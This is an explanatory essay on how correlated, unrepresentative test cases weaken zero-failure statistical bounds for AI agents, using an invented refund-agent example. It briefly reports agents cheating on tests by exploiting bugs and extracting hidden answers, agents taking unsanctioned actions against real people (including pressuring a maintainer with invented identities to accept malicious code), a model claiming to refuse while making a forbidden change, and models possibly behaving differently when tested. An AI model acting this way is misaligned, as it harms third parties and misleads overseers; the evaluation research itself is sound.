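# How correlated and unrepresentative test cases weaken the assurance from repeated AI agent trials

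## What a series of trials without failure shows

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as search records, send messages or move money. Before an organisation lets an agent act unsupervised, testers have it attempt each of a set of tasks repeatedly and count the serious failures. They often find none. Several hundred attempts without a serious failure look like good evidence that such failures are rare, and statisticians have a standard way to estimate how rare. But the estimate depends on conditions that agent tests often do not meet. Testers tend to reuse a small number of tasks many times, and those tasks can differ from the work the agent will do in use.

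In an invented example, a retailer plans to let an agent settle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then pays, declines or hands the request to staff. The testers write 30 test cases, each a task with a fixed starting state (a particular customer, order and message) and a rule for judging the outcome. The agent attempts each case ten times, and each attempt is called a run. The testers repeat cases because a language model's output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting state can end differently. Of the 30 cases, 27 are routine requests and three are disputed claims, for example where the courier's log shows a delivery and the customer denies it. In real use, 80% of requests are routine and 20% are disputed. The testers worry most about an irreversible payment beyond the agent's authority, which they call a critical failure. They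 have recorded none in 300 runs.

The testers want to know the failure rate p, the probability that a run drawn from the intended use ends in a critical failure. On the count alone, the best single guess is 0%, but a clean record can also come from luck. A fair die shows no six in ten throws about 16% of the time, so such a streak doesn't show that the die has no six. The testers therefore need to work out how large p could be before 300 clean runs would be implausibly lucky.

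### The zero-failure bound

If every run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, then n runs in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If the refund agent's true failure rate were 2%, it would pass 300 runs in a row only 0.2% of the time. The chance rises to 4.9% at a true rate of 1%, 22% at 0.5%, and 74% at 0.1%. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 2% but almost none against a rate of 0.1%.

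By convention statisticians draw the line at a chance of one in twenty. They look for the rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The solution is the upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence. It is 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure, 5.8% after 50, and 0.99% after 300. For the refund agent, 0.99% is only a nominal bound, because the calculation uses the nominal trial count (the total number of runs) and treats each run as independent.

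The bound is easy to estimate in one's head. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3 and the bound to about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. It is still close at 20, giving 15% where the exact figure is 14%.

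Surgeons have faced a problem much like the refund testers'. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The rule of three put the upper bound on the rate of such injuries between 0.4% and 12%, depending on the series. One of the papers had declared keyhole appendectomy the method of choice. Eypasch and colleagues called such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on single studies.

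The table sets the bound beside the chance that an agent with a known true rate would pass every run.

| Clean runs | Upper bound (95%) | Rule of three | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5.0% |

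Testers can also run the calculation backwards before testing to find how many clean runs a claim needs. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), where c is the confidence level and p is the upper bound on the failure rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that, at 95% confidence, 29 clean trials keep the bound below 10%, 299 keep it below 1% and 2,995 keep it below 0.1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that act on networks, applies the same rule by planning a few hundred runs per condition, so that zero damaging runs can support a claimed rate of less than 1%. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires about ten times as many runs, which soon becomes a practical limit. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites a requirement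 of 4.61 million successful tests to support a claim of one failure in a million at 99% confidence.

Whether zero failures is good enough depends on the tolerated failure rate, which testers should set before they see the result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a small test in which an automated evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components. This gives an upper bound of 13.91% on the rate of wrong admissions. That was enough for the label "safety confirmed" because the tolerance had been set at 20% in advance. The same result would not have met a tolerance of 10%.

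### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper bound over many uses. Suppose a thousand teams each run 300 independent trials of an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1%. About 49 teams will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.99%, which is slightly too low. The other 951 or so will see at least one failure and calculate a higher bound, which is correct. At least 95% of the bounds are therefore correct, as intended, but every team that saw no failures has a wrong one.

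The refund testers therefore cannot say there is a 95% probability that their agent's failure rate is below 0.99%. This mistake is common, and *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) distinguishes confidence intervals from credible intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, while a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues confuse the two when they define confidence as a lower bound on the probability that a reliability statement is correct.

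A statement of the second kind needs a prior, a description of how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Even priors that statisticians offer as neutral can give different results. If the refund testers treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand, 300 clean runs give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%, almost the same figure as the confidence bound. Jeffreys' prior, which is also standard, puts more weight near the two ends of the scale and lowers the figure to 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this conflict is a reason to use whatever real information is available. It also warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations as though they were the expected rate.

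With a bound of 0.99%, the agent's true failure rate could be 0.9%, 0.009% or zero. As Srivastava puts it, "a bound is not a measurement", so this one does not mean that the agent fails about once in a hundred runs.

### Why the usual error bar fails at zero

Most published error bars for AI tests come from the normal approximation, which treats the observed average as if it followed a bell curve around the true one. For an observed failure fraction f in n runs, the 95% interval is f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). When f = 0, the term after the ± sign is also zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the testers had proved that failure was impossible. This happens after three runs without failure just as it does after 3,000. Bowyer and colleagues show the same zero-width interval on a real benchmark of tool use with 20 questions. Even outside this extreme case, their simulations show that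 with samples of up to about a hundred, intervals of this type contain the true value much less often than they should.

If the testers see any failures, the zero-failure formula no longer applies, and they can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning. For k failures in n runs, its upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. Setting k = 0 gives the formula above. One critical failure in the refund agent's 300 runs would raise the upper bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, and two would raise it to 2.08%.

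Clopper–Pearson intervals are called exact because their coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, but they are often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation whose coverage is closer to 95% on average, or a Bayesian interval. That seems sensible for ordinary accuracy scores, but less so for a safety claim based on a clean record. With no failures in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.89%, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.9% would produce that record 6.6% of the time, more often than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. The exact limit is about a tenth of a percentage point higher and guarantees at least 95% coverage.

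### How often a flawed agent passes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the last column of the table for 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of completing 520 independent trials without a failure, and a system with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. Because both would usually pass, a pass is only weak evidence that a system has the lower rate. By Kaur's calculation, it multiplies the odds that the system has the higher rate rather than the lower one by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence.

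Even a critical failure rate of 0.1% can matter, because the bound applies to a single run and an agent in use makes many. If the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, that rate means about ten unauthorised payments a month. At the nominal bound of 0.99%, the chance of at least one such payment in the first hundred independent requests is 63%.

Test results are harder to extend from one run to many when attempts build on each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent at each stage from a prepared state and check whether it gets past. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment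 before evaluators could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. From the same 40 failures, the paper's basic formula gives 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the answer is only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

### The four assumptions

The nominal bound of 0.99% depends on the assumptions that the runs are independent, the cases come from the intended use, the testers record every failure, and the agent and its setting stay the same.

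Multiplying probabilities to get (1 − p)^n is valid only if the trials are independent. The refund testers have 300 runs but only 30 cases. An agent that has handled a disputed claim correctly nine times will probably do so a tenth time, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. Statisticians discount such repetition by a factor called the design effect. Testers can also mistake the steps of one trial for separate trials. In Kaur's example, an expert who probes a model with a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last reply, has carried out only one trial. Prompts and responses are easily confused too. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic counted 4 prompts out of 328 on which the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the testers sampled five per prompt, 1,640 in all.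 The report does not state how many of those were bad, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response from the published count.

The test cases must also come from the intended use, in the right proportions. Ashmore describes the model behind such claims as an urn of balls, where each ball is a possible input and the mixture matches the inputs the software will receive in operation. Some inputs can be harder than others, but as long as testers draw them at random, p is the average over the urn. When testers choose the cases themselves, they measure the average over their own choices, which can differ. Kaur gives the extreme case in which all the failures lie in a region that testers almost never sample and users almost always enter, so a clean record places no limit on the failure rate in use. The refund agent's test is less extreme, but disputed claims made up 10% of its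 runs and will make up 20% of its work, and the testers tried only three different disputed claims.

The record of passes and failures may also be wrong. Large automated tests need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each outcome was correct, and Ashmore notes that for some systems it is hard to build one that covers every requirement. If the refund testers check only the agent's closing message to the customer and not the payment ledger, an unauthorised payment followed by a polite and accurate-sounding message counts as a pass. The 0.99% bound then applies only to failures that the oracle catches.

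Finally, the result applies only to the system tested. Srivastava defines that system as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context, and proposes that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date and a list of the components on which it depends. In his worked example, also a synthetic refund agent, a major model update invalidates the evidence that depends critically on the model, and the claim it supported returns to "unresolved". Nobody has yet validated these rules in practice, but it is hard to dispute that 300 runs of last month's model do not count as 300 runs of this month's. The setting can also change while the agent stays the same. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates measured from prepared starting states are an upper limit on those from the states an agent reaches by itself in deployment, and they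 say that the audit does not test this. Kaur adds a possibility peculiar to AI systems, that a model may detect the test and behave differently during it.

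## Defining failure and severity before testing

The refund testers calculated the nominal bound of 0.99% from zero critical failures in 300 runs, and both counts depend on definitions. Suppose the agent pays the right amount to the right customer but skips the identity check that company policy requires, or the payment system crashes halfway through a run. The testers have to decide whether the skipped check is a failure and whether the interrupted run belongs in the total. If they decide after seeing the results, they can often find a defensible interpretation that keeps the failure count at zero, and the bound then loses its 95% guarantee.

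### Which events count as failures

The choice of scoring rule can change a result more than twentyfold. In June the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement.

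Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative, so it was not a neutral choice.

METR was measuring capability, so it made sense to count cheating as failing the task. The refund testers, however, are looking for rule-breaking itself. If their agent gets a large refund through by editing the field that records a manager's approval, recording the run as "task not completed" would hide the violation they are testing for, so such runs need their own outcome category. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so the testers should finalize the agent's instructions along with the scoring rule.

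Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a definition of failure must cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. These include policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use. On this view, the refund agent fails when it skips the identity check, even if the customer turns out to be genuine. This rule is sensible for a test because an agent that doesn't check identities will eventually pay an impostor, and the testers' 30 cases may not include one. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, which seems too broad for a bound on critical failures. As they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so the count would depend on a reader's opinion of a text that might be misleading.

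### Actions, runs and cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident that could be counted in three ways. In July, its staff tested seven models on simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it.

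Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included an unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions in total, an average of 0.16 per run, which is not a probability. The rate per action would instead divide 19 by the total number of actions the agents took. The 8.2% also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

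AISI also warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Some runs were also connected, because one agent left accounts and files on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. An evaluator could therefore accurately report 19 actions, 10 runs or a few connected episodes.

Testers should choose the unit for the tolerated failure rate. The retailer counts refund requests, so its unit is the run, and a run with three unauthorised payments counts as one failed run. The testers can record the number of payments separately as part of the damage.

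Choosing a smaller unit produces a smaller percentage without adding evidence. If the refund agent takes five actions per run, its 300 clean runs contain 1,500 clean actions, and the zero-failure bound falls from 0.99% per run to 0.20% per action. But each request involves five actions. Under the same assumption of independence, a 0.20% chance of failure per action gives a 0.99% chance of at least one failure per request, which equals the original per-run bound.

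The testers could also count the cases that the agent failed at least once in ten attempts. With 30 clean cases the upper bound is 9.5%, but this bounds the share of cases that the agent would fail at least once in ten tries, and a customer makes each request only once. A count of failing cases resembles a count of faults in software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a classic study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, an agent that very rarely fails on each of many cases can be safer than one that often fails on a single common case.

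A test plan also needs to define where a run begins and ends. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support agent for billing disputes, where each run is one conversation. The conversation starts with a new request and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to staff, the customer giving up, or a fixed limit on the number of exchanges. Zhao would accept a given version of the agent only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% per conversation. Such failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that the dispute is settled. The threshold is hypothetical, but because the population, unit, severity and statistical test are all fixed, anyone can calculate beforehand that meeting it takes 119 independent conversations without such a failure.

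### Unfinished tasks and damage

When the refund agent hands a disputed claim to staff, it leaves the refund unfinished but does no harm, whereas when it promptly pays a fraudulent claim, it completes the task but loses the money. A single pass rate doesn't separate task completion from harm. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person. That rewards the right behaviour, but an agent that handed over every request would get a perfect score despite being useless. Testers therefore need two figures, one for completed tasks and one for runs without damage.

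In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) built a benchmark, AgentRelBench, around this distinction. Its 20 tasks are set in a simulated company's customer-service and IT-support systems. Every run begins with a fresh copy of the database. When the run ends, a program checks the whole database for changes that the task's author did not list as permitted. Any such change counts as damage, even if the agent also completed the task. A mistake within the permitted changes counts only as a failed task.

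The same rules cover runs that crash. If the agent made an unauthorised change before the error, the run counts as damage. If it changed nothing, the run counts as undamaged, but Khurdi also calculates a cautious upper figure that counts every such run as damage. On a task about reassigning customer cases, for example, the model deepseek-v3.2 caused damage in none of 16 runs, but six of them crashed without a change, so the cautious figure is 6 in 16. On the same task, mistral-small-24b caused damage in 10 of 16 runs. Nine of those ten crashed after the change, so a tester who discarded all crashed runs would have reported one damaging run in seven.

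Khurdi also separates two meanings of "irreversible". Some damage cannot be undone with the tools available, such as a deleted record or a message sent outside the company. Other damage can be undone technically, but the act still broke a rule, as when a field changed without approval is later reset. For the refund agent, a transfer to a fraudster who empties the account is irreversible in the first sense. A payment above the agent's limit that staff recover the next morning is irreversible only in the second. The testers defined a critical failure as an irreversible payment beyond the agent's authority, so they must now decide whether the recovered payment counts.

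### What AgentRelBench found

The experiment had 2,128 runs of nine models from six families. Khurdi used four of the models while developing the tasks, kept three unseen until the main test, and fixed the criteria for confirming each claim before that test. Two Claude models followed in a pass that the plan had labelled exploratory. Under the main protocol, each model attempted a task 8 or 16 times, except for one task that some models attempted 32 times.

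One task led to damage in all six model families. The agent is asked to reopen an incident and to advance a change to a computer system. The change needs a review board's approval, and none is on record, so the agent should reopen the incident and stop. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on this task in 5 of 32 runs and on no other task. The smallest model, llama-3.1-8b, caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks. More capable models generally caused damage on fewer tasks, but the models also differ in family and training, so Khurdi makes no causal claim.

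The task also shows how much the count of damaging runs depends on the definition of damage. The three unseen models had 20 damaging runs on this task. In 18 of them, the agent edited a description, a plan or some notes but left the status of the change alone. Those edits were outside the task's scope, but they seem reversible in both of Khurdi's senses. A tester who defined damage as moving an unapproved change forward would have counted 2 damaging runs instead of 20.

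No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 in 16 runs. A single test run can therefore come out clean on a task where the agent sometimes causes damage. In the development pool, 13 pairings of a model with a task produced damage at least once in eight runs. Khurdi calculated that a single run of these pairings would miss the damage 80% of the time on average. The three unseen models yielded only five such pairings, with a miss rate of 57.5%. The plan had required at least eight pairings, so Khurdi reports this figure as underpowered and not as a confirmation.

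The 80% is probably too low for these models and tasks. A pairing with a true damage rate of 2% would enter the pool only 15% of the time, and its measured rate would then be at least one in eight. The method therefore leaves out most of the rarest dangers and overstates the rate of those it includes. However, Khurdi wrote the tasks to make damage frequent and intermittent, and tuned their difficulty on two of the development models, so the results do not show how common such damage is in ordinary work. They are also only weak evidence that tasks that cause damage every time are rare. None of the five damaging pairings among the unseen models failed every time, but by the zero-failure formula, up to 45% of such pairings still could.

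The evidence supports the conclusion that one clean run per case is not enough to certify an agent that takes actions. Khurdi goes further and concludes that task audits before deployment cannot certify such an agent at all, but repeated runs would expose damage at these rates.

Even a carefully written plan was ambiguous. It required a pooled miss rate above 50% among the unseen models but didn't specify whether each pairing should count equally. The rate is 57.5% with equal weights and 49.4% with weights proportional to the number of damaging runs. Khurdi disclosed both. Testers can find such gaps beforehand by applying their rules to invented results.

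Evaluators can also test the rules on scripted runs. Each AgentRelBench task came with three scripts: one that completes the task properly, one that must register as damage, and one that must register as a harmless failure. Such checks are worthwhile because benchmarks and test setups can contain errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope.

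### Who or what assigns the severity

AgentRelBench derives severity from the database changes. A low-severity change affects information that staff can easily restore, a medium-severity change corrupts the state of a workflow, and a high-severity change destroys something or reaches the outside world. A run's severity is that of its worst change. Where a damaged record contains a price or cost, the program also adds up the money involved. No language model does any of the grading, so anyone with the same records will get the same result.

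A fixed rule of this kind can still give strange results. In one run, mistral-small-24b reassigned 189 customer cases unrelated to its task, yet the run scored as low severity. The rule scores a run by its most severe single change, and reassigning one case is low severity. Khurdi rightly left the rule alone, because adding a weight for volume would have meant changing the scores after seeing the results. Testers who have not yet started can account for volume in their rule, for instance by rating any change to more than ten customers' records as at least serious.

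Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the full record of each τ-bench conversation, look for violations of four rules and grade the severity of each violation as low, medium or high. The rules covered unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks and resistance to customers who try to persuade the agent to bypass policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the 15 models tested.

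A judge that reads the conversation can notice a skipped identity check, which may leave no trace in the database. But what the agent writes can also mislead the judge. In AgentRelBench, one model said it was refusing in 12 of 16 runs while making the forbidden change. Rabanser and colleagues list model judging among their study's limitations, and Zhao notes that model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. If the testers revise the judge or its instructions during testing, the measured failure rate can change even when the agent stays the same.

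The refund testers should use the ledger to establish which payments were made and for how much, and use a model judge only to identify breaches of procedure. People should review a sample of the judge's verdicts. An unauthorised payment in the ledger should count as a failure regardless of the judge's verdict.

### A tolerated rate for each class

Once the testers have severity classes, they can set a tolerated failure rate for each, as aviation does. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is far stricter than anyone would demand for a broken reading light.

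Suppose the retailer defines three classes of failure. A minor failure is one that staff can correct at little cost, such as a wrong reason code. A serious failure is a wrong amount or a wrongly declined claim, and a critical failure is the irreversible unauthorised payment. The retailer tolerates minor failures in 5% of runs, serious ones in 1% and critical ones in 0.01%. At 10,000 requests a month, those limits are about 500 minor failures, 100 serious ones and one critical one. The zero-failure formula gives the number of independent clean runs needed for each class.

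| Class | Tolerated rate | Clean runs for this class alone (95%) | Clean runs if all three bounds must hold together (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 59 | 80 |
| Serious | 1% | 299 | 408 |
| Critical | 0.01% | 29,956 | 40,942 |

The same runs can test for all three classes of failure, so the critical class determines how many runs are needed. After 300 runs with no failures, the testers' nominal upper bound on the critical failure rate is about a hundred times the tolerated rate.

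The last column corrects for making several claims at once. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of three is too low can reach 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims, which leaves each bound a 1.67% chance of error, or a confidence level of 98.33%. The classes are related here because all three results come from the same runs, but the correction remains valid. If the agent has no serious failures in 300 runs, the bound is 0.99% before the correction, just inside the tolerance, and 1.36% after it, which exceeds the tolerance.

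If the testers will release the agent only when it passes all three tests, they don't need the correction, and the ordinary 95% level is enough for each test. An agent whose critical failure rate is above the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing the critical test, so it has at most a 5% chance of being released. The testers do need the correction if they want to publish the three bounds as a joint 95% statement, or if they would announce whichever classes passed.

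Zero-failure testing is also poorly suited to the minor class. An agent with a true minor failure rate of 2%, well within the tolerance, would complete 59 runs without a minor failure only 30% of the time. Allowing some failures and using the Clopper–Pearson bound makes more sense. If the refund agent has six minor failures in its 300 runs, that bound is 3.9%, which is below 5%.

### Expected loss and its weights

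Severity can also serve as a weight. The expected loss per run is the sum, over all classes, of the failure rate times the cost of one failure:

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃.

The retailer assigns a loss of 1 to a minor failure and 1,000 to a critical failure. Six minor failures in 300 runs then give an average loss of 0.02 per run, which is also the total because the testers recorded no serious or critical failures. This calculation assumes that the critical failure rate is exactly zero, the same error as putting a zero-width interval around a clean record. The rate could be as high as the upper bound of 0.99%, in which case critical failures would add 9.9 per run, about 500 times the observed loss. Reducing that possible addition to 0.02 would take about 150,000 independent clean runs.

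The 9.9 is a limit only if a critical failure can cost at most 1,000. If the agent can send payments of any size, a single payment could exceed 1,000. The retailer can fix this outside the test by having the payment system reject payments above a set amount.

Severity weights can be criticized as arbitrary, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reflect subjective choices. They weight low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. That ratio seems much too low for an agent that handles money, and the choice of ratio can reverse a decision between two versions. Suppose version A of the refund agent has minor failures in 2% of runs and critical ones in 0.001%, while version B has minor failures in 0.5% and critical ones in 0.01%. B has the lower expected loss if a critical failure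 counts as much as four minor ones, but A does if it counts as much as 1,000.

But the testers don't need the exact cost. The two versions break even when a critical failure costs about 167 times as much as a minor one, so the retailer only has to judge whether the real ratio is higher or lower. If an average minor failure costs £2 of staff time, the retailer has to judge whether an unauthorised payment costs more than about £330, which will often be clear. Where reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the testers should report that the comparison depends on the weight given to critical failures.

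Setting separate tolerances for each class of failure also implies weights. If the retailer accepts minor failures 500 times as often as critical ones, and is willing to lose the same amount to each class, it is treating a critical failure as roughly 500 times as bad. A plain count of failures weights them all equally, which is harder to defend than most explicit weights.

More seriously, a single weighted score can rate rare, high-severity violations the same as more frequent, low-severity ones, and better weights only partly fix this. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. Rabanser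 and colleagues therefore report safety separately from their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

A weight of 1,000 would separate these two agents only if the severe failure occurred during the test. If the refund agent's true critical failure rate were 0.1%, critical failures would add an average of 1 to the loss per run. The agent would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 independent runs without one, and with six minor failures its measured loss would again be 0.02. The retailer should therefore use the separate tolerances to decide whether to release a version, and expected loss to choose between versions that have met them.

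## Drawing test cases that represent the intended use

The retailer's tolerated failure rates apply to requests from real customers, but the refund agent has so far faced only requests that its testers wrote. Disputed claims make up 10% of the test runs and 20% of real requests, and the two sets may differ in other ways that nobody has counted. To correct for these differences, the testers need a usage profile, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. It lists the kinds of request the agent will meet and how often each occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes testing against such a profile as established practice for conventional software, backed by industry standards, but still at an early stage for machine learning.

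### Why a clean record may not carry over

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays every claim about a parcel lost abroad and handles all other requests correctly. Such claims make up 5% of real requests but only 0.1% of the collection from which the testers draw. The agent has a 74% chance of passing 300 independent runs drawn from that collection. The nominal bound of 0.99% on the error rate is correct for the collection, where the true rate is 0.1%, but the error rate in use is 5%, about five times the bound.

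A clean record therefore limits the failure rate in use only if the testers can assume something that links the two mixtures. One sufficient assumption is that no kind of request is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Let P(x) be the share of request x in use, Q(x) its share in the test, and f(x) the agent's chance of failing on it. Then

rate in use = Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ B × Σ Q(x) f(x) = B × rate in the test.

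Disputed claims are twice as common in the refund agent's real use as in its test, and routine requests are slightly less common. If the test cases of each kind are typical of that kind, B is 2 and the bound for real use is at most 1.99%. In the example of parcels lost abroad, B is 50, and the same calculation gives a nearly useless bound of 50%.

Kaur compared the harmful requests in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. Based on shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A neural network that compares sentences by meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a clean result on one does not necessarily extend to the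 other.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because ordinary queries are too varied to resemble most things closely. Kaur also notes that the sample covers ordinary use, not attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble what real attackers send, as it is meant to. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The comparison is therefore good evidence against reading a clean AdvBench result as a harm rate for everyday conversations, but it doesn't show how well the benchmark represents attacks.

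Even when the requests match perfectly, an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

### Building the profile

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given usage profile. The same model can therefore be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. For example, a clothes shop with few disputes and an electronics shop with many could run identical refund agents and see quite different failure rates.

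HIP-LLM assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, and it excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. The refund agent fits only if it starts every request afresh. If it remembers earlier customers, the testers have to profile whole sequences of requests rather than single ones.

Testers can most easily build a profile from a log of past requests. The retailer's staff have settled refunds for years, so testers can draw past requests at random, remove the names and use them as test cases. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a proposal for testing agents on representative situations, also suggests using incident reports, collections of known attacks and experts' lists of risks. For each kind of situation, it recommends estimating how often it arises and how serious a failure would be. Testers should record these two estimates separately. If they draw extra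 cases where a failure would be serious, the failure rate in the sample will not match the rate in actual use, and they will need the frequencies to correct it.

A log also records only past requests, which may differ from future ones. Customers may write differently to an agent than to a member of staff, and people who volunteer to try an early version may not resemble later users. Fraudulent requests are even harder to represent, because fraudsters look for whatever works and change their requests when they find it, so past frequencies are not a reliable guide. Zhao separates reliability under intended use from security against attackers, and holds that a claim about one cannot replace an argument about the other.

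If there is no log, experts can estimate the shares. Asking them for the frequency of every combination soon becomes impractical, because four attributes of a refund request with five possible values each give 625 combinations. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) instead asks experts for the frequency of each value by itself, which takes 20 numbers here, and for a description of how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then works out the frequency of each combination and generates test cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock developed the method for automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track.

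How often features occur together matters as much as how often each occurs. Suppose 10% of refund requests concern orders above £500 and 20% are disputed. If the two are unrelated, 2% of requests are both expensive and disputed. If every request for an expensive order is disputed, the figure is 10%. An agent that fails only on expensive, disputed requests would fail five times as often in the second case, but an expert who listed the two frequencies separately would give the same numbers in both cases.

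The testers then divide the requests into strata, groups of requests that they expect to be about equally difficult for the agent. They must be able to place a request in its stratum before they know the right answer. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models that extract official hazard warnings for chemicals, but they divided the chemicals by the number of warnings in the official record, which is part of the answer. They acknowledge that sorting a log of real requests this way would need a substitute that is visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule. The testers of the refund agent can sort requests by whether they are disputed, because the courier's log and the customer's message are there from the start.

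### Weighting each stratum by its share of use

If w₁, w₂ and so on are the strata's shares of use and p₁, p₂ and so on are the failure rates within them, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

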